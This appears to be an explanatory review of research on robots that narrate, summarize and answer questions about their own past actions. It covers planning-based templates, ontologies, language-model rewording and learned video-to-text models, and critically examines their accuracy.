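Most people used the menu to ask for all the information (69 of 88) about the whole route (67), and 77 chose lefts and rights over landmarks. These choices don't fit well with the idea that ordinary users want short reports about places, although a landmark on an unfamiliar grid means less to people than the kitchen in their own building. Because 53 people changed their preferences at least once, a robot that asks only at the start would often end up with the wrong setting.

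### Asking the robot for its reasons

*WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that answers questions from a person walking with a robot. The person can ask why the robot made its latest move, how sure it is about that move, and why it didn't do something else. The program bases its answers on the scores the robot used to choose the move.

The robot travels without a map and chooses one small movement at a time. It first applies a few fixed rules, such as heading for a target in plain view and keeping away from walls. If these rules don't determine the movement, 11 small procedures called Advisors each score every possible action from 0 to 10. For example, one gives higher scores to actions that bring the robot close to the target, and another to actions that take it to unfamiliar places. The robot takes the action with the highest total.

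A high score means little from an Advisor that scores everything highly. The program therefore calculates how far Advisor *i*'s score for action *k* lies from that Advisor's average, measured in standard deviations:

*t*ᵢₖ = (*c*ᵢₖ − *c̄*ᵢ) / σᵢ

Suppose two Advisors each give the chosen action a score of 10. The first scores the other three actions 0, 1 and 1, so its *t* is 1.49 and the program expresses its support as "want". The second scores them 0, 8 and 9, so its *t* is 0.71 and the program leaves that Advisor out of the explanation. The program presents an Advisor with a *t* of −0.75 or below as a reason against the move. The robot might explain that it moved forward a lot to get close to the target, although it didn't want to go somewhere it had already been.

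To explain why it rejected another action, the program compares each Advisor's *t* for the two actions and mentions only the Advisors with a clear preference. For the question about confidence, it combines the chosen action's lead over the others with a measure of agreement among the *n* Advisors:

*G* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the action's total score divided by 10*n*

When *G* is above 0.45, the robot can say that its reasons conflict. But *G* depends only on the total of the Advisors' scores, so it doesn't show whether they agree. If four Advisors all give an action a middling 5, then *p* is 0.5 and *G* is 0.5, its highest value. The program treats this agreement as a conflict, so the robot wrongly describes the numbers it really used.

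Korpan and colleagues ran the program in simulation on trips to 230 destinations on an office floor. It explained 107,902 decisions, about 470 per trip, in an average of 2.5 milliseconds each. A readability formula rated the language at about the level of an 11- or 12-year-old, but they had not yet tested the program with people. Explaining a single decision could show why the robot turned slightly right, but hardly why it was ten minutes late.

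### What people want to know

The designers of these systems all chose the kinds of question to start with. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, instead asked 100 people what they would want to know from a household robot. Each person saw four or five of 15 short videos of robots cooking, cleaning and folding laundry, and two of seven written lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. For each video or list, participants wrote two questions about the robot's behaviour in the scene and two more that such a robot should be able to answer.

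After removing commands and unclear entries, the researchers had 1,893 questions, which one researcher sorted into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them. The table compares the categories with what the 2016 axes can express.

| Category | Share | Example | Within reach of the 2016 axes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | Whether it switched off the washing machine | Only where it went |
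| Abilities | 12.6% | Whether it can work faster | No |
| Assessment of the task | 10.7% | Whether the food is cooked enough to be safe | No |
| Why | 9.8% | Why it bumped into the bed | No |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | What there is to make a meal with | No |
| Time | 6.5% | How long it took to tidy the room | Only how long a route took |
| How the robot knew | 6.4% | How it tells clean dishes from dirty ones | No |
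| Mental state | 6.2% | Whether it enjoyed the task | No |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if it drops something | No |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | How it picked the items for a lunchbox | No |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Whether it will dry the dishes | Only a planned route |
| Technical details | 2.7% | Whether it needs charging | No |

About a third of the questions fall into the three categories that the axes partly cover, and most of those are about dishes or food rather than routes. Finer settings wouldn't help much, because the axes select and reword facts about a route, and answering most of these questions requires other kinds of facts.

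The shares partly reflect how the researchers asked for questions and whether people were asking about a written list or a video. One prompt told people to think of questions that would make the robot explain itself. Another invited them to go beyond what they had seen, which probably encouraged questions about abilities. Questions about details of what the robot did made up 36% of those about the lists and 16% of those about the videos. The lists left out more of these details, and they are closer to what someone would have when they come home to a robot's report.

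People also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each question. Questions about potential issues scored highest, at 4.01, although they were fairly rare. Why-questions, which researchers in this field have studied the most, scored second lowest, at 3.58. The 76 people with little experience of robots asked about what the robot had done and the state of the house more often than the other 24 did.

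Wachowiak and colleagues followed this in 2026 with *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics*, in which the robot's software attaches records to the individual steps of the robot's plan. A language model selects the steps relevant to a question and combines their records into an answer. The researchers tested it on 180 questions about six plans. The user no longer has to choose a setting but still has to ask a question.

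### The question nobody thinks to ask

People tend to ask about things that have caught their attention. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a study of robots helping with daily kitchen cleaning, in which people wanted an explanation more when the robot's behaviour surprised them. But people can't be surprised by behaviour they didn't see. Suppose a CoBot scrapes a glass door on the seventh-floor bridge and still delivers its package on time. The person at the office has no reason to ask about the bridge, and someone who asks how long the trip took will get a correct answer that doesn't mention the door.

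Letting the listener narrow the report can make this worse. In the 2016 demonstration, the restriction to the open area still applied when the user then asked for coordinates. A user who narrows a report to the elevator and forgets to widen it again won't hear about the bridge, however much detail they request.

A person can ask a general question such as "Did anything go wrong?" without knowing what happened, but people seldom do. Of the 1,893 questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected, only 21 (about 1%) were about whether there had been any problems. Many of the participants had just watched the robot at work, so the figure might be higher among people who had been away.

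The robot could also volunteer the information. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) cites an experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that explained its failures unasked and found it more trustworthy and intelligent than one that waited for a question. Either way, the robot can mention the scraped door only if its software registered the contact and classed it as a problem. If the log contains only a brief stop on the bridge, the robot will answer that nothing went wrong.

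## How can a robot report tasks other than travel?

A route consists only of movements from one point to the next, but housework also involves objects, hands, tools and purposes. At a given moment, a kitchen robot may be moving its right hand nine centimetres, picking up a box of cereal and laying the table for breakfast. All three descriptions are true, and the program has to choose one. Steps can also fail in ways that the robot's path doesn't show, since a robot that drops a cup on the way to the sink drives the same route as one that delivers it.

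### The kitchen robot of 2017

*Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience* (Zhu, Perera and colleagues, 2017) adapted the CoBots' method to ARMAR-III, a humanoid robot with a mobile base, two arms and five-fingered hands. It described the robot's work at three levels. A task is a whole job, such as preparing a salad. An action is one step of the robot's plan, such as grasping, pouring or wiping, together with the hand, place and object involved. A primitive action is something the sensors can detect directly, such as a straight stretch of driving or a short movement of one hand.

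While the robot works, a program writes four types of log entry:

| Entry | When the program writes it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| **Action** | A step of the plan begins | Name, details, start and stop times |
| **Drive** | The base receives a new intermediate target | Position and heading at both ends, times |
| **Hand movement** | At intervals while a hand moves | Which hand, position at both ends, times |
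| **Grasp or release** | The bend of the fingers changes by more than a threshold | Object, time |

None of these entries has a field for the outcome, even though the software that monitors the base distinguishes successful drives from failed ones. The test for a grasp is also weak, because the fingers also bend when they close on nothing. The robot could therefore report that it grasped a cup when its hand was empty.

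To replace coordinates with names, the program uses three maps. They hold the fixed furniture, a set of marks that people placed by hand (such as the table centre and the fridge handle), and the movable objects. The program usually picks the nearest item on the map. To describe which way a hand is moving, it compares directions instead:

θ = arccos(**r** · **q** / (|**r**| |**q**|))

Here **r** points from the start to the end of the hand's movement, and **q** points from the same start to a mark. The robot names the mark with the smallest angle θ, as in "the hand moved to the table centre".

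The 2016 axes also changed. The user now selects part of the record by time and object instead of locality. A new "semantic" axis determines whether the report describes tasks, actions or primitive actions. Abstraction and specificity still set the vocabulary and the number of details, but only for primitive actions, while reports of actions have a fixed amount of detail.

In the sample report on actions, the robot moves from the sideboard to the sink in one second, picks up a green cup with its right hand in four seconds, moves to a place setting and puts the cup down. The steps are clear enough, but the listener has to guess that the robot was laying the table.

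The sample report on primitive actions is worse, because one sentence says the robot moves its right hand from the table centre to a table corner "for a total of 44.345375 mm", while the system's own map puts those two marks about 800 millimetres apart. The hand probably crossed from the area nearest one mark into the area nearest the other, and the template described this as a movement between the marks themselves. The template for driving avoids this problem with the words "in the vicinity of".

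In another sentence, the robot turns 223 degrees in one second. That figure is the difference between the two logged headings, but the log entry doesn't show which way the robot turned, and a turn in the other direction would have been only 137 degrees.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated the system in a simulator, which they chose so that no grasp or drive would fail. They showed that the reports changed with the settings, but did not test the reports on users. They had introduced the system as a way to tell people what happened when a task goes wrong, but their evaluation included no failed tasks.

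### Sentences from a task plan

The kitchen system needs a template for each combination of action and setting. *PlanVerb* instead builds sentences from the plan, so it can work with any robot whose planner uses a standard planning language. In such a language, a programmer lists each action's parameters, the conditions that must hold before the action, and its effects. The planner then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

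In *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022), the programmer adds a few grammatical tags to each action. The tags for driving give the verbs "go", "travel" and "move", name the robot as the subject, and supply phrases for the start and the destination. An exclamation mark indicates a phrase that the report must keep. The program conjugates the verb, so the same tags work for future and completed steps. However, it uses the past tense based on how far the plan has advanced, not on sensor confirmation of the result.

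The program can also use the planning language to work out an action's purpose. Two actions have a causal link if the first has an effect that the second requires. Grasping a cup, for example, makes it possible to put the cup on the table. Canal and colleagues added a fourth axis, explanation, which sets how many of these links the robot reports, from none to all. When someone asks why the robot grasped the paper, it replies that this will allow it to place the paper on the office shelf later. That answer describes the plan correctly, but it doesn't explain why the robot took this paper and not the one beside it.

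A plan often contains runs of similar steps, which *PlanVerb* merges using two rules. If consecutive steps repeat an action with only one parameter changed, the program lists the differing values. If one action ends where the next begins, the program joins the two and keeps the point between them as a "via". The invented plan below is for a robot that carries dishes on a tray.

| Steps in the plan | Merged account |
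|---|---|
| 1. Go from the hall to the dining room<br>2. Go from the dining room to the kitchen | I went from the hall to the kitchen (via the dining room). |
| 3. Pick up the cup from the counter<br>4. Pick up the plate from the counter<br>5. Pick up the bowl from the counter | I picked up the cup, the plate and the bowl from the counter. |
| 6. Go from the kitchen to the dining room | I went from the kitchen to the dining room. |
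| 7. Put the cup on the table<br>8. Put the plate on the table<br>9. Put the bowl on the table | I put the cup, the plate and the bowl on the table. |

The program reports the nine steps in four sentences, and at the highest level of abstraction it also drops the "via". But if the robot has no tray and carries the three dishes one at a time, the job takes 13 steps, with a drive between each pick-up and the next put-down. The program can then merge only the first two steps, so the report has 12 sentences.

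Canal and colleagues showed 42 people two accounts of a plan for two office robots and asked why the plan included particular actions. One account listed every step without reasons, and the other merged steps and included causal links. About half of the participants answered correctly with the first account, compared with more than 80% with the second, but the second stated many of the answers outright. The survey therefore supports including reasons for people who will ask about them. It can't show whether merging steps helped, because both features changed together. No robot carried out the plan, so nobody could check either account against events.

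### Names for larger pieces of work

Merging shortens a list of steps, but a program needs a name for the whole group of steps before it can say "I laid the table". A hierarchical planner can provide that name because it divides a task into named subtasks before it chooses individual actions. Younes, Bailly and colleagues used such a planner in *Automatic Verbal Depiction of a Brick Assembly for a Robot Instructing Humans* (2022) to divide a toy-brick arch into two pillars and a beam. The robot could then say "To finish the red tower" before telling a person where to put the next brick.

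The 40 participants tended to prefer instructions that mentioned structures, but these instructions didn't always help them. In scenes with several structures already on the board, they placed bricks correctly most often when the instruction mentioned none of those structures. The participants had to follow instructions, whereas someone who reads a report afterwards doesn't have to place anything. Still, if there are three towers, "the tower" is ambiguous in a report as well as in an instruction.

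Named levels also let a listener start with a short account and ask for more detail. LeMasurier et al. (2024) describe a method by Han and colleagues that sorts the parts of a behaviour tree, a common way of programming robots, into goals, subgoals, steps and actions. The robot answers briefly from the upper levels and uses the lower ones to answer follow-up questions.

### Who supplies the words?

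All of these systems depend on people to supply phrases. Somebody labelled the CoBots' corridors, placed the marks in the kitchen and tagged the verbs in the plans. Where nobody has written a suitable phrase, the program uses an internal name. ARMAR-III, for example, reported that it had grasped "vitaliscereal" and moved its hand to "tableCorner1". A developer can tolerate such names, but each new building, object and action adds to the work of supplying phrases.

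A CoBot leaving an elevator couldn't always tell which floor it was on and relied on people nearby to confirm it. In 2017, Selvaraj tried to automate this floor label by training a neural network to recognise the floor from a photograph of the scene outside the elevator.

Because there were only three training photographs of each of the six floors, Selvaraj started from a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures of places. Selvaraj then trained it both to name the floor and to produce similar internal descriptions for pictures of the same floor and different ones for pictures of different floors.

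The network identified the correct floor in all 30 test photographs, five from each floor. Selvaraj took them at a similar time of day and in a similar setting to the training photographs, and did not study the effect of passers-by. A crowd outside the elevator or a rearranged lobby might have changed the result. Even 30 independent successes would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and these photographs were far from independent. An error would be serious in a report, because a wrong floor would also make the location of every later corridor and office wrong.

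The network chose among six floor names that a person had supplied, and adding a seventh floor would require new photographs and training. But the same approach could label things that aren't on a map. Selvaraj suggested, for example, counting the people in view and marking part of a path as crowded. Vision-language models later removed the need to train a network for each label.

### Facts from an ontology, wording from a language model

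Labels give a program words for things, but it also needs information about how those things are related. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them, so that a program can draw conclusions from stored facts. *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) presents an ontology for comparing two plans.

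In one example, someone asks a robot for a drink. The robot finds a plan to fetch tea, with six steps and an expected time of 27 seconds, and a plan to fetch cola, with eight steps and an expected time of 59 seconds. Logical rules applied to these numbers and each plan's cost show that the tea plan is shorter, is faster and has a lower cost. It counts as better because it has the advantage on all three measures. If one plan had a lower cost and the other were faster, neither would count as better.

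In February 2026, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, applied the method to finished work and added a language model. In their laboratory, a person and a robot arm inspected trays of 12 metal cases for computer drives. The robot left a case to the person whenever it was unsure whether the case was damaged. The system turned recordings of 18 such runs into reports in four steps:

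1. A program calculates the number of inspections in each run, the total time, and a cost, which is the number of times the robot was unsure.
2. It stores these values in the ontology, applies the comparison rules and marks each value as typical or atypical.
3. For any two runs, it retrieves the facts in which they differ and joins them into a stiff but complete narrative.
4. A language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b, rewrites the narrative. Its instructions are to make the text shorter and easier while keeping the meaning.

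The program calculates what is typical from the runs themselves. For each property, it sorts the *n* values and finds the narrowest interval that contains at least 68% of them. With *k* = ⌈0.68*n*⌉, it finds the position *i* that minimizes *x*₍ᵢ₊ₖ₋₁₎ − *x*₍ᵢ₎. For 18 runs, *k* is 13. A run is typical only if all three of its values fall within their intervals, so an unusually quick run is also atypical.

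The 18 runs form 153 pairs, so the researchers compared 153 narratives with their rewritten versions at each of three levels of detail. They measured reading ease with the Flesch score, which is higher for texts with shorter words and sentences.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
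| **2** | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| **3** | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

At the third level, the average narrative takes about 12 minutes to read aloud, and the rewritten version takes less than one. When a simulated user asked for a shorter version, the model cut the rewritten text by about half. In one case, though, it turned a narrative of 4,876 words into 941 words of bullet points that were even harder to read than the original.

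The researchers say that the ontology guarantees logical consistency. This holds for the narrative, which contains only stored facts, conclusions that follow from them and a few connecting words, but the stored facts could still be wrong. In the paper's example, the slower run has 18 inspections and the robot was unsure three times. With 12 cases and a second look at each doubtful one, there should have been 15 inspections. The person may have rechecked three more, or one of the numbers may be wrong. None of the rules would detect the mismatch, because they compare values between runs and don't check whether the values within a run agree.

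The guarantee also stops at the fourth step, because nothing in the system checks the model's sentences against the facts before the user reads them. The similarity score can't detect factual errors reliably because it only compares how often words occur. If the model swapped the two runs and wrote that the slower one was faster, the words would be the same and the score wouldn't change. In the published example, the narrative gives the time as 28.20 without a unit, and the model wrote "28.20 time units", a small, harmless addition that went unchecked. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues recommend that users inspect the explanations for their own applications. They did not test the explanations on readers.

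### Templates or free wording?

Few people would listen to 12 minutes of the ontology's narratives, even though the sentences are correct, so people want a language model to reword them. Templates also make mistakes, such as reporting a 44-millimetre hand movement as if it were 800 millimetres. The hand template is misleading whenever a short movement crosses between two marks, so a developer who notices this once can correct all future reports by adding "near". A language model, however, may reword 152 narratives correctly and swap two runs in the next, so reading the first 152 won't reveal the mistake.

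*Combining Episodic Memory and LLMs for the Verbalization of Robot Experiences* (Plewnia and Asfour, 2025) describes a system from the same Karlsruhe institute as the kitchen robot. This system divides the work the other way round, using a language model to understand the question and a template to word the answer. GPT-4o-mini matches the question to a known pattern, such as "Which objects did you see [place] the last time you [action]?", and fills in the blanks. Ordinary code then searches the robot's memory and puts the result into an answer template. If no pattern fits, GPT-4.1 writes a new pattern and the code for it.

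They tested this on 87 recorded tasks by the humanoid robot ARMAR-7, with 17 types of question. When GPT-4.1 wrote the patterns and code alone, the system answered 53.1% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.4% after one of the researchers corrected the code or wrote it where the model had failed. On questions about how many objects were in a place, it rose from 10% to 100%. The model had no success with questions that drew on several parts of the memory, such as where the robot was when it last heard a certain sentence. The templates were therefore reliable largely because an expert had prepared them, which is the labelling problem again. People also had to supply the spoken names for objects and actions by hand.

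Plewnia and Asfour compared the hybrid, on 12 types of question, with a system in which a language model searches the memory and writes the whole answer. That system gave five fully correct answers and two that mixed correct information with errors. The hybrid got four types right at the first attempt and five more after small corrections, and gave no partly correct answers. Once the patterns existed, it used 418 tokens (pieces of text a model processes) per question, compared with 48,200 for the purely model-based system. The model-based system was better at describing what an action involved, and the hybrid was better at counting and at recalling incidental details. Twelve types are too few to rank the two on accuracy, but the difference in token use is clear. In 2026, Plewnia and Asfour extended the hybrid to report on people as well as objects and actions.

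Other researchers stopped using templates. In *Deep Episodic Memory for Verbalization of Robot Experience* (2021), Bärmann, Peller-Konrad and colleagues trained a neural network to answer questions from more than a thousand recorded episodes. With this approach, nobody has to write sentences by hand, but the answers are less predictable because their wording isn't fixed.

A robot that answers with templates can still misunderstand the question. Both systems in the 2025 comparison sometimes confused "what", "when" and "where", and a template can then produce a true sentence that answers a different question. The hybrid's answers can repeat part of the question, which lets the listener notice some of these errors. If someone asks about the dishwasher and the answer begins "The last time I opened the fridge", the listener can tell that the robot misunderstood.

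## Can a robot learn to report from what its camera saw?

In 2021, while other researchers were training robots to follow instructions, Chad DeChant and Daniel Bauer of Columbia University proposed that robots should also learn to report on their work. The published version, *Toward robots that learn to summarize their actions in natural language* (2022), calls for robots that concisely summarize what they have done, answer questions about those summaries, and learn from people's replies. DeChant and Bauer later worked on summaries and questions. In *Learning to Forget* (2026), Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues tried a form of learning from replies, in which a user's feedback changes what a robot keeps in its memory.

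The office and kitchen robots had plans or logs that listed each action by name. A robot controlled by a neural network may have no such record, because the network can turn camera images directly into wheel rotations and joint movements. If the data contain no entry for "pour", a program has to recognise pouring in the video before it can report it.

### Instructions in reverse

To learn to report what a robot's camera saw, a program needs many recordings of a robot at work, each with a correct description. *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language* (DeChant and Bauer, 2022) uses recordings and descriptions from ALFRED, a collection in which a virtual robot does chores in simulated rooms. Other researchers had built ALFRED for the opposite purpose, developing programs that carry out chores from written instructions.

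An automatic planner worked out the robot's actions in ALFRED, and people then watched the videos and wrote instructions to match. These instructions described what the robot had already done, so DeChant and Bauer could swap the input and the output. Their program receives the video and has to produce the sentence.

ALFRED also contains two kinds of planner record, a short plan and a longer list of small movements such as "MoveAhead". DeChant and Bauer produced one-sentence summaries from each kind and checked 50 summaries of each by hand.

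| What the model started from | Summaries without errors |
|---|---|
| Plan | 98% |
| List of small movements | 96% |
| Video frames, turned into a plan first | 54% |
| Video frames, turned into a list of movements first | 46% |
| Video frames alone | 38% |

Summaries generated from the plan were nearly perfect, and they matched what the robot did because every action in ALFRED succeeds. DeChant and Bauer warned that plans would be less reliable in the real world.

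They recommended building on the two-stage method, in which one model turns the frames into a plan and another turns the plan into a sentence. The evidence for it is weak. The difference between 54% and 38% is 27 sentences against 19, which could be chance, and the automatic scores for the two methods differ by less than four points out of 100. The published breakdown of errors for frames alone also can't be right, since it lists errors in at most 56% of the summaries, although 62% contained one.

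DeChant and Bauer also tried to produce longer, step-by-step descriptions from the plans. The model filled the gaps with plausible details, many of them wrong.

### One model for summaries and questions

DeChant, Akinola and Bauer (2023), in *Learning to Summarize and Answer Questions about a Virtual Robot's Past Actions*, trained a single model to do both jobs from video frames. In symbols, the model is a function *a* = *F*_θ(τ, *q*), where τ is the sequence of frames, *q* is the question or request, *a* is the answer, and θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. It works in four steps:

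1. An image encoder processes the selected frames one at a time. This is a network from CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions. For each frame it produces a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell.
2. A small "bridge" network reduces each cell to 32 numbers, or 1,568 for the whole frame, and converts these into a list of 768.
3. The language model T5 represents each piece of text as a list of the same length, so the frames and the words of the question can form one sequence.
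4. T5 reads the sequence and writes the answer.

The researchers froze the image encoder, so training did not change it. They trained the bridge from scratch and fine-tuned T5, continuing its training on the new task. The bridge has about 3.4 million adjustable numbers and T5 has 223 million.

The researchers replayed each episode in the simulator and noted which objects came into view. A program then produced questions from these notes, the plans and people's step-by-step descriptions. The published collection has 486,704 questions for the training episodes alone.

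The table gives an example of each of the nine question types and the share of each type that the model answered correctly. "Seen" rooms appeared in the training data, though in different episodes, while "unseen" rooms did not.

| Question type | Example | Correct answer | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object, yes/no** | Was there a fork? | Yes | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| **Object, either/or** | Was there an egg or an apple? | Apple | 99.0% | 96.6% |
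| **Action, yes/no, simple wording** | Did you go to the desk? | No | 97.5% | 89.2% |
| **Action, yes/no, human wording** | Did you turn right, move to the counter in front of the dishwasher? | Yes | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| **Action, either/or** | Did you slice the apple or wash the apple? | Slice the apple | 98.8% | 92.3% |
| **Just before, simple wording** | What came just before "go to the garbage can"? | Cool the apple | 94.8% | 86.5% |
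| **Just before, human wording** | What came just before "turn right, move to the bin that is left of the stove"? | Cool the apple | 92.7% | 81.8% |
| **Just after, simple wording** | What came just after "put the knife in the fridge"? | Go to the sink basin | 95.9% | 81.5% |
| **Just after, human wording** | What came just after "place the knife inside the refrigerator on the left of the mug"? | Go to the sink basin | 91.1% | 73.0% |

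The model also wrote summaries at two lengths. For the apple episode, the correct short summary, written by a person, is "throw out a chilled piece of apple". The long summary is the plan in plain English. The robot goes to the countertop, picks up a knife, slices the apple, puts the knife in the fridge, picks up the apple, cools it in the fridge and puts it in the garbage can.

Only the long summary mentions that the knife is now in the fridge. The short sentence describes the result a robot should achieve, and a knife in the fridge is not a result anyone would request. A model trained on such sentences will tend to leave out side effects, including this one, which would matter to someone looking for the knife.

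### Why long summaries fail more often

DeChant and colleagues counted a long summary as correct only if it matched the reference text completely. By this measure, 85.0% were correct in seen rooms and 47.5% in unseen rooms. Yet 96.9% of the words were correct in seen rooms and 94.5% in unseen rooms.

The two measures are compatible because a long summary has many steps to get wrong. Suppose a summary has 12 steps and the model has a 94% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.94¹², or about 48%.

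A mistake also affects few words. In one published example, the model wrote "mug" twice where the reference had "cup", and the whole summary counted as wrong although the other 19 of the 21 words were correct. Some mismatches are harmless, such as "go to the counter" instead of "go to the apple" when the apple is on the counter, so exact matching somewhat understates the model's accuracy.

Word precision makes it look better, partly because phrases like "go to the" occur in every summary. The researchers trained another version of the model with the same images for every episode, so that it could learn nothing from them. Almost none of its long summaries were right, but nearly half of their words were. (Word-overlap scores have other weaknesses, which matter for judging any report.)

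This version also answered between 26% and 61% of the before-and-after questions correctly, depending on the type, because household routines are predictable. The researchers dropped one kind of question, about whether one action happened at any time before another, because the model could answer more than 80% of them without useful images. The full model did much better than this version, so it used the video. But the episodes follow such regular routines that the scores are weak evidence of how it would report a robot doing something unusual.

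A follow-up question doesn't always expose an error. In one episode, the robot moved a book, but the model called it a pen in the long summary, the short summary and its answer to a question about what came just before another action. In unseen rooms, when an answer to a simply worded "just after" question left out an object, the long summary left out the same object 73% of the time. The figure was only 5% for yes/no questions about objects, which suggests that "Was there a book?" would be a better check on the summary than "What did you do next?"

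DeChant and colleagues also asked 100 questions about things the robot had never done, so the right answer was always "no". Half were about ordinary chores outside the training data, such as watering the plants, and half were about absurdities, such as learning German. In seen rooms, the model answered 83% of the chore questions correctly and 64% of the absurd ones. A listener would more easily believe a false report that the robot had watered the plants than one that it had learned German.

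DeChant's dissertation, *Learning to Remember, Summarize, and Answer Questions about Robot Actions* (2025), adds a method for predicting such errors. A second network uses the first network's internal activity or output to estimate the first network's accuracy on that input. A robot could use this estimate to mark doubtful answers.

### From answering questions to writing summaries

A simulator can produce questions and answers in bulk, while a person has to write each short summary. DeChant and colleagues therefore tested whether a model could learn about an object from questions alone and then mention it correctly in a summary.

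The researchers ranked the objects by how common they were and picked five at random from the 11th to the 30th. During training, the model answered questions about the episodes in which the robot handled these objects but never practised summarising those episodes. They then tested the model on new episodes with the same objects. The table shows how many long summaries were exactly right.

| Training on episodes with the five objects | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
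|---|---|---|
| No questions or summaries | 0% | 0% |
| Yes/no and either/or questions | 0.6% | 0% |
| Before-and-after questions | 56.6% | 29.9% |
| All questions | 51.9% | 30.2% |
| All questions and summaries | 85.0% | 47.5% |

The model couldn't even name the objects in its summaries without the questions, but with them it got about half of the long summaries right in rooms it had seen before. The figures are averages of three runs with different sets of objects, and the runs varied too much to show whether all the questions together work better than the before-and-after questions alone.

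DeChant and colleagues concluded that the model had formed internal representations of the objects that it could use for both tasks. Another, simpler explanation for much of the gain is that before-and-after questions let the model practise the summary in pieces. The answer to such a question, for example "put the pen on the desk", has exactly the same wording as one step of a long summary. Yes/no questions give no practice in writing an object's name, and in an either/or question the model can copy the name from the question.

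Short summaries are a better test of the researchers' explanation because people wrote them in their own words. In seen rooms, training on all the questions raised the share of reference words in the model's short summaries from 40% to 48%. The fully trained model reached 57%. In unseen rooms, the share fell slightly, from 43% to 41%. So some knowledge of the objects probably carried over, but not reliably. When the researchers held out a verb instead of five objects, nothing carried over.

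### A memory that also used internal signals

The 2021 deep episodic memory by Bärmann and colleagues in Karlsruhe used many inputs in addition to camera images, including the robot's joint angles and position, the objects and people it had detected, the planner's current goal and action, and whether that action had succeeded or failed. The system saved a snapshot of these inputs at least every five seconds and whenever the action changed.

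The Karlsruhe system used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to compress each snapshot into a list of numbers. A small version of T5 then combined these lists with the question and wrote the answer. The system had to compress its experience before anyone asked about it, as a robot with a long-term memory must, whereas DeChant's model processed the frames and the question together.

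Bärmann and colleagues trained a model on recordings from a simulated kitchen with three objects and five locations. It answered 54% of the questions correctly when its memory held one episode, and 23% when it held ten. A version given the questions but no recordings got about 20% right, so the memory barely helped at ten episodes. That version answered 59% of the questions by saying it had tried and failed to move the juice and the red cup to the countertop.

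Removing the camera images made little difference, and with a single episode the system did slightly better without them (57%). A program had generated all the training questions from the planner's entries, so the network could answer them without the images and learned to ignore them.

The researchers also tested the system on recordings from the real robot ARMAR-III. It correctly answered 39.3% of the computer-generated questions about single episodes. When people wrote the questions, it got three out of 13 right, and nine of its answers had nothing to do with the question. DeChant's model was not tested on questions written entirely by people. The human wording in its questions came from ALFRED's descriptions of single steps, which a program inserted into fixed phrases such as "What did you do just before".

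### What the simulated rooms leave untested

DeChant's systems have never had to describe a failure, so they may well report a dropped cup as a successful grasp. The Karlsruhe recordings included failed actions, but the planner supplied the outcome, so the network did not have to recognise failures in the images.

DeChant and Bauer also pointed out that the chores in ALFRED vary little and need only a small vocabulary, and that the episodes are much shorter than a real robot's working day. Many test episodes had the same plan as a training episode. When the researchers removed these repeats from the 2022 tests that used plans, only 244 of 820 descriptions remained for seen rooms and 298 of 821 for unseen rooms.

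The choice of frames also helped the models, because ALFRED's makers had selected at least one for every small movement. A real robot's video does not come with these movements marked, and a program that picks frames at regular intervals could miss the moment when the knife goes into the fridge.

### General models in place of special training

Large pretrained models have made much of this training unnecessary. DeChant and the Karlsruhe researchers worked together on *Episodic Memory Verbalization using Hierarchical Representations of Life-Long Robot Experience* (Bärmann, DeChant and colleagues, 2024), which gave general models a few examples of the task, or none, instead of training a network on a large set of recordings and matching answers. The system in *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) uses a language model to combine short narrations of single events into a summary of a real robot's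 whole run.

*IndEgo* (2025) cut first-person recordings of industrial work into one-minute clips and had vision-language models without special training describe the main actions in each. Another language model then judged whether each description meant the same as a person's, which avoids penalising harmless differences in wording. But a description of the main actions in a minute can easily leave out something that takes two seconds.

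Some researchers still train robots to write summaries, but no longer need people to write the examples. In *MEM* (2026), a robot's control model updates a short text about what it has done so far. An off-the-shelf language model wrote the training examples from a list of subtasks and whether each had succeeded. The researchers told it to keep only what still mattered for the rest of the task. This makes sense for notes that help the robot choose its next action, but they could omit a spill that the owner would want to know about because it no longer affects the task.

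*MotorMind* (2026) describes a system that gives general vision-language models different jobs through written instructions. One job is to keep notes about the robot's run, using a log of its movements and measurements. Another is to compare the scene before and after a step and decide whether the step happened. The instructions for this job include the robot's claim about the step but allow the model to disagree with it.

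## How can a robot answer questions about weeks or months of activity?

Most of the recordings described so far last a few minutes, but the owner of a robot that has done housework for two months may ask when it last watered the plants, or what it did last Tuesday. The simplest way to answer is to turn the whole history into text and give it to a language model with the question. This discards nothing before the owner asks, but it works well only for short histories.

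### The cost of reading everything

In 2024, Bärmann and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that accepted up to two million tokens at once. They used histories made up of simulated household episodes, each about six minutes long. With 50 episodes, or roughly five hours of activity, answering one question required about 1.06 million tokens of input. At that rate, an eight-hour working day would require about 1.6 million. A history of 100 episodes exceeded the model's limit.

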